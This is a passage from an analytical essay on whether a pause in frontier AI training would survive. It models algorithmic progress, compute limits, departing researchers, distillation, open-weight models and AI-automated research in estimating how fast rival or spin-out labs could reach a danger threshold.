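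**Three years with compute limits on everyone.** Suppose that crossing the threshold with today's methods takes 100 times as much compute as anyone can gather without inspectors noticing. Crossing it undetected then requires a 100-fold improvement in efficiency, which takes about 60 months if r is 2.5. If departing researchers bring a 1.5-fold improvement, the time falls to about 55 months, which is still well after month 42.

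Whether this pause survives depends much more on r than on the leavers. It survives if r stays below about 3.7 without them, or below about 3.3 with them. If r is 6, someone reaches the threshold in about 31 months even without the leavers' help. Compute limits would probably lower r, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a treaty that also restricted research would lower it further.

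### If compute is the real limit

The table gives a Chinese lab or a spin-out lab the same six months for the last stretch as the incumbents. But Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's advantage over China comes more from having about nine times as much AI compute than from its few months' lead in research. With k = 9 and the current r, the formula shows that it would take 29 months of improvements in methods to make up for a ninefold shortage of chips.

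If progress were proportional to compute, six months of American work would take 54 months with a ninth of the chips, and even the three-year pause without limits would hold. That assumption is extreme, since Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier despite the chip shortage. However, they had American models to copy, and in a pause they would soon run out of new ones.

New labs have an even bigger handicap. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, the $650 million that Recursive Superintelligence raised would last six days.

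A shortage of chips also makes the departing researchers' knowledge less valuable, because some methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a series of improvements over about a decade cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8 at very small scale and about 3,360 at large scale. Most of the large-scale gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one such improvement can look like a steady flow of new ones as labs add compute. A method that gives an incumbent a 1.5-fold gain might therefore do much less for a small company, so k depends partly on which lab receives the method.

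But compute limits might also work less well than the 60 months suggest. If much of the measured r comes from scaling up old ideas, nobody knows how quickly people would find new ones when they could not scale at all. They might find very few, or they might turn to methods that work well on few chips.

### Leaks that don't need anyone to resign

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares ways a lab with a tenth of the compute might keep up, including hiring researchers, gossip, and working out methods from public information. It argues that these together probably couldn't make up for a tenfold gap. Researchers move in both directions, and labs with more compute can copy those with less. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they have learned from others hasn't let them skip the experiments.

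Distillation looks more powerful. Epoch AI thinks it might reduce the compute a lab needs several times over, though the evidence is patchy. If "several" means three, distillation is worth about 14 months at the current r, compared with 5.3 for the leavers' assumed 1.5-fold improvement. The leavers' methods would have to be twice as good to match it. However, distillation can only bring a lab close to the model it copies, and rivals that already distil have had part of the benefit. Leavers could also tell rivals about an unreleased model, which those rivals can't distil.

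Rivals can also copy a result without hiring anyone who worked on it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, using limited public information. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, the gap between open and closed models closes as others work out how a leading lab made its latest advance, then reopens with the next one.

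The gap can close abruptly. In May 2026, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported. (Benchmarks are not the same as cyber capabilities, so Amodei may still have been right.)

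Open-weight models also make spin-out labs more dangerous. Epoch AI finds that the best ones have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Suppose a new lab starts from one of these, spends a month raising money and four getting chips, and then closes the four-month gap at the pace the frontier used to move. Counting the month before its founders left, it would catch up in month 10 and cross the threshold in month 16, two months before the labs in a one-year pause. Because the new lab relies on both its founders' knowledge and the open model, a rule that dealt only with departing staff would leave the open model unaddressed.

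### When AI does more of the research

Automation speeds up some stages of a spin-out lab's path much more than others. If released models let its founders rebuild their old methods in one month instead of four, the fast lab crosses the threshold in month 16, before a one-year pause ends. But AI research tools barely speed up fundraising, chip delivery or the training run. Together with the assumed month before the founders leave, those stages take nine months, so a pause shorter than that would end before a lab like this crossed the threshold, even if rebuilding took no time.

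When a pause begins also matters. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, argues that each new model speeds up work on the next, so the last fifth of the progress to dangerous capabilities will take less time than the fifth before it. If the incumbents pause only when they are close to those capabilities, anyone outside the pause will have a short distance left to cover and better released models to help.

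Tadepalli gives a reason to think that a shortage of chips would still hold a newcomer back. In that paper's model, AI research accelerates without extra people or chips only if the share of research tasks AI can do and the work each chip does on the tasks AI can already do both grow fast enough. Better efficiency in effect adds automated researchers, but a lab with few chips starts with few of them. Large numbers of weaker models also can't replace a better one if some tasks are beyond them.

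On past trends, the first condition looks fairly easy to meet, while the second is almost exactly borderline. Efficiency has grown by 0.92 log points a year and research staff by 0.86. That is a ratio of 1.07, and anything above 1 is enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, although Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. Even a company with millions of automated researchers might have trouble dividing up their work, according to a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

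A faster r reduces the danger from leavers in one way and increases it in another. It makes their knowledge worth fewer months to a rival. But AI progress took off by itself in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth, and in none of those with the slowest fifth. If a takeoff is close, reaching it even three weeks early could matter a great deal, so leavers might determine which lab gets there first even when their knowledge saves a rival the least time.

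### When managers expect people to leave

Managers have to decide on a pause before they know who will leave or what those people will take with them. For example, a company might plan a six-month pause when its nearest rival is a year behind. If r is 2.5, departures reduce the gap to 6.7 months and the pause just survives. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for r, they reduce it to less than a month and the pause fails badly. A manager who wants to keep training can defend using the lower estimate.

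The same manager would also have to assume that the departing researchers know something the rival doesn't. If they had only a one in four chance of bringing a 1.5-fold improvement, the expected loss at the current r would be about 1.3 months. That is worth planning for, but it is a weak reason to call off a six-month pause.

Companies could also reduce the shock by preparing their staff. After its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI stated that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world has to pace it (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Researchers who have heard this from their employer for a year have less reason to feel betrayed when a pause begins, and those who strongly disagree may already have left.

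Pachocki wants labs to adopt common limits based partly on prediction error, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan also points out that prediction error doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a researcher who moved to a rival observing the same limit could still help it improve its reinforcement learning.

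A pause under such a limit would have no fixed end date. Some researchers would stay because it might end in two months. Those thinking of founding a lab would have to persuade investors that the pause would last at least 13 months, so investors would be betting that the incumbents' safety research would go slowly.
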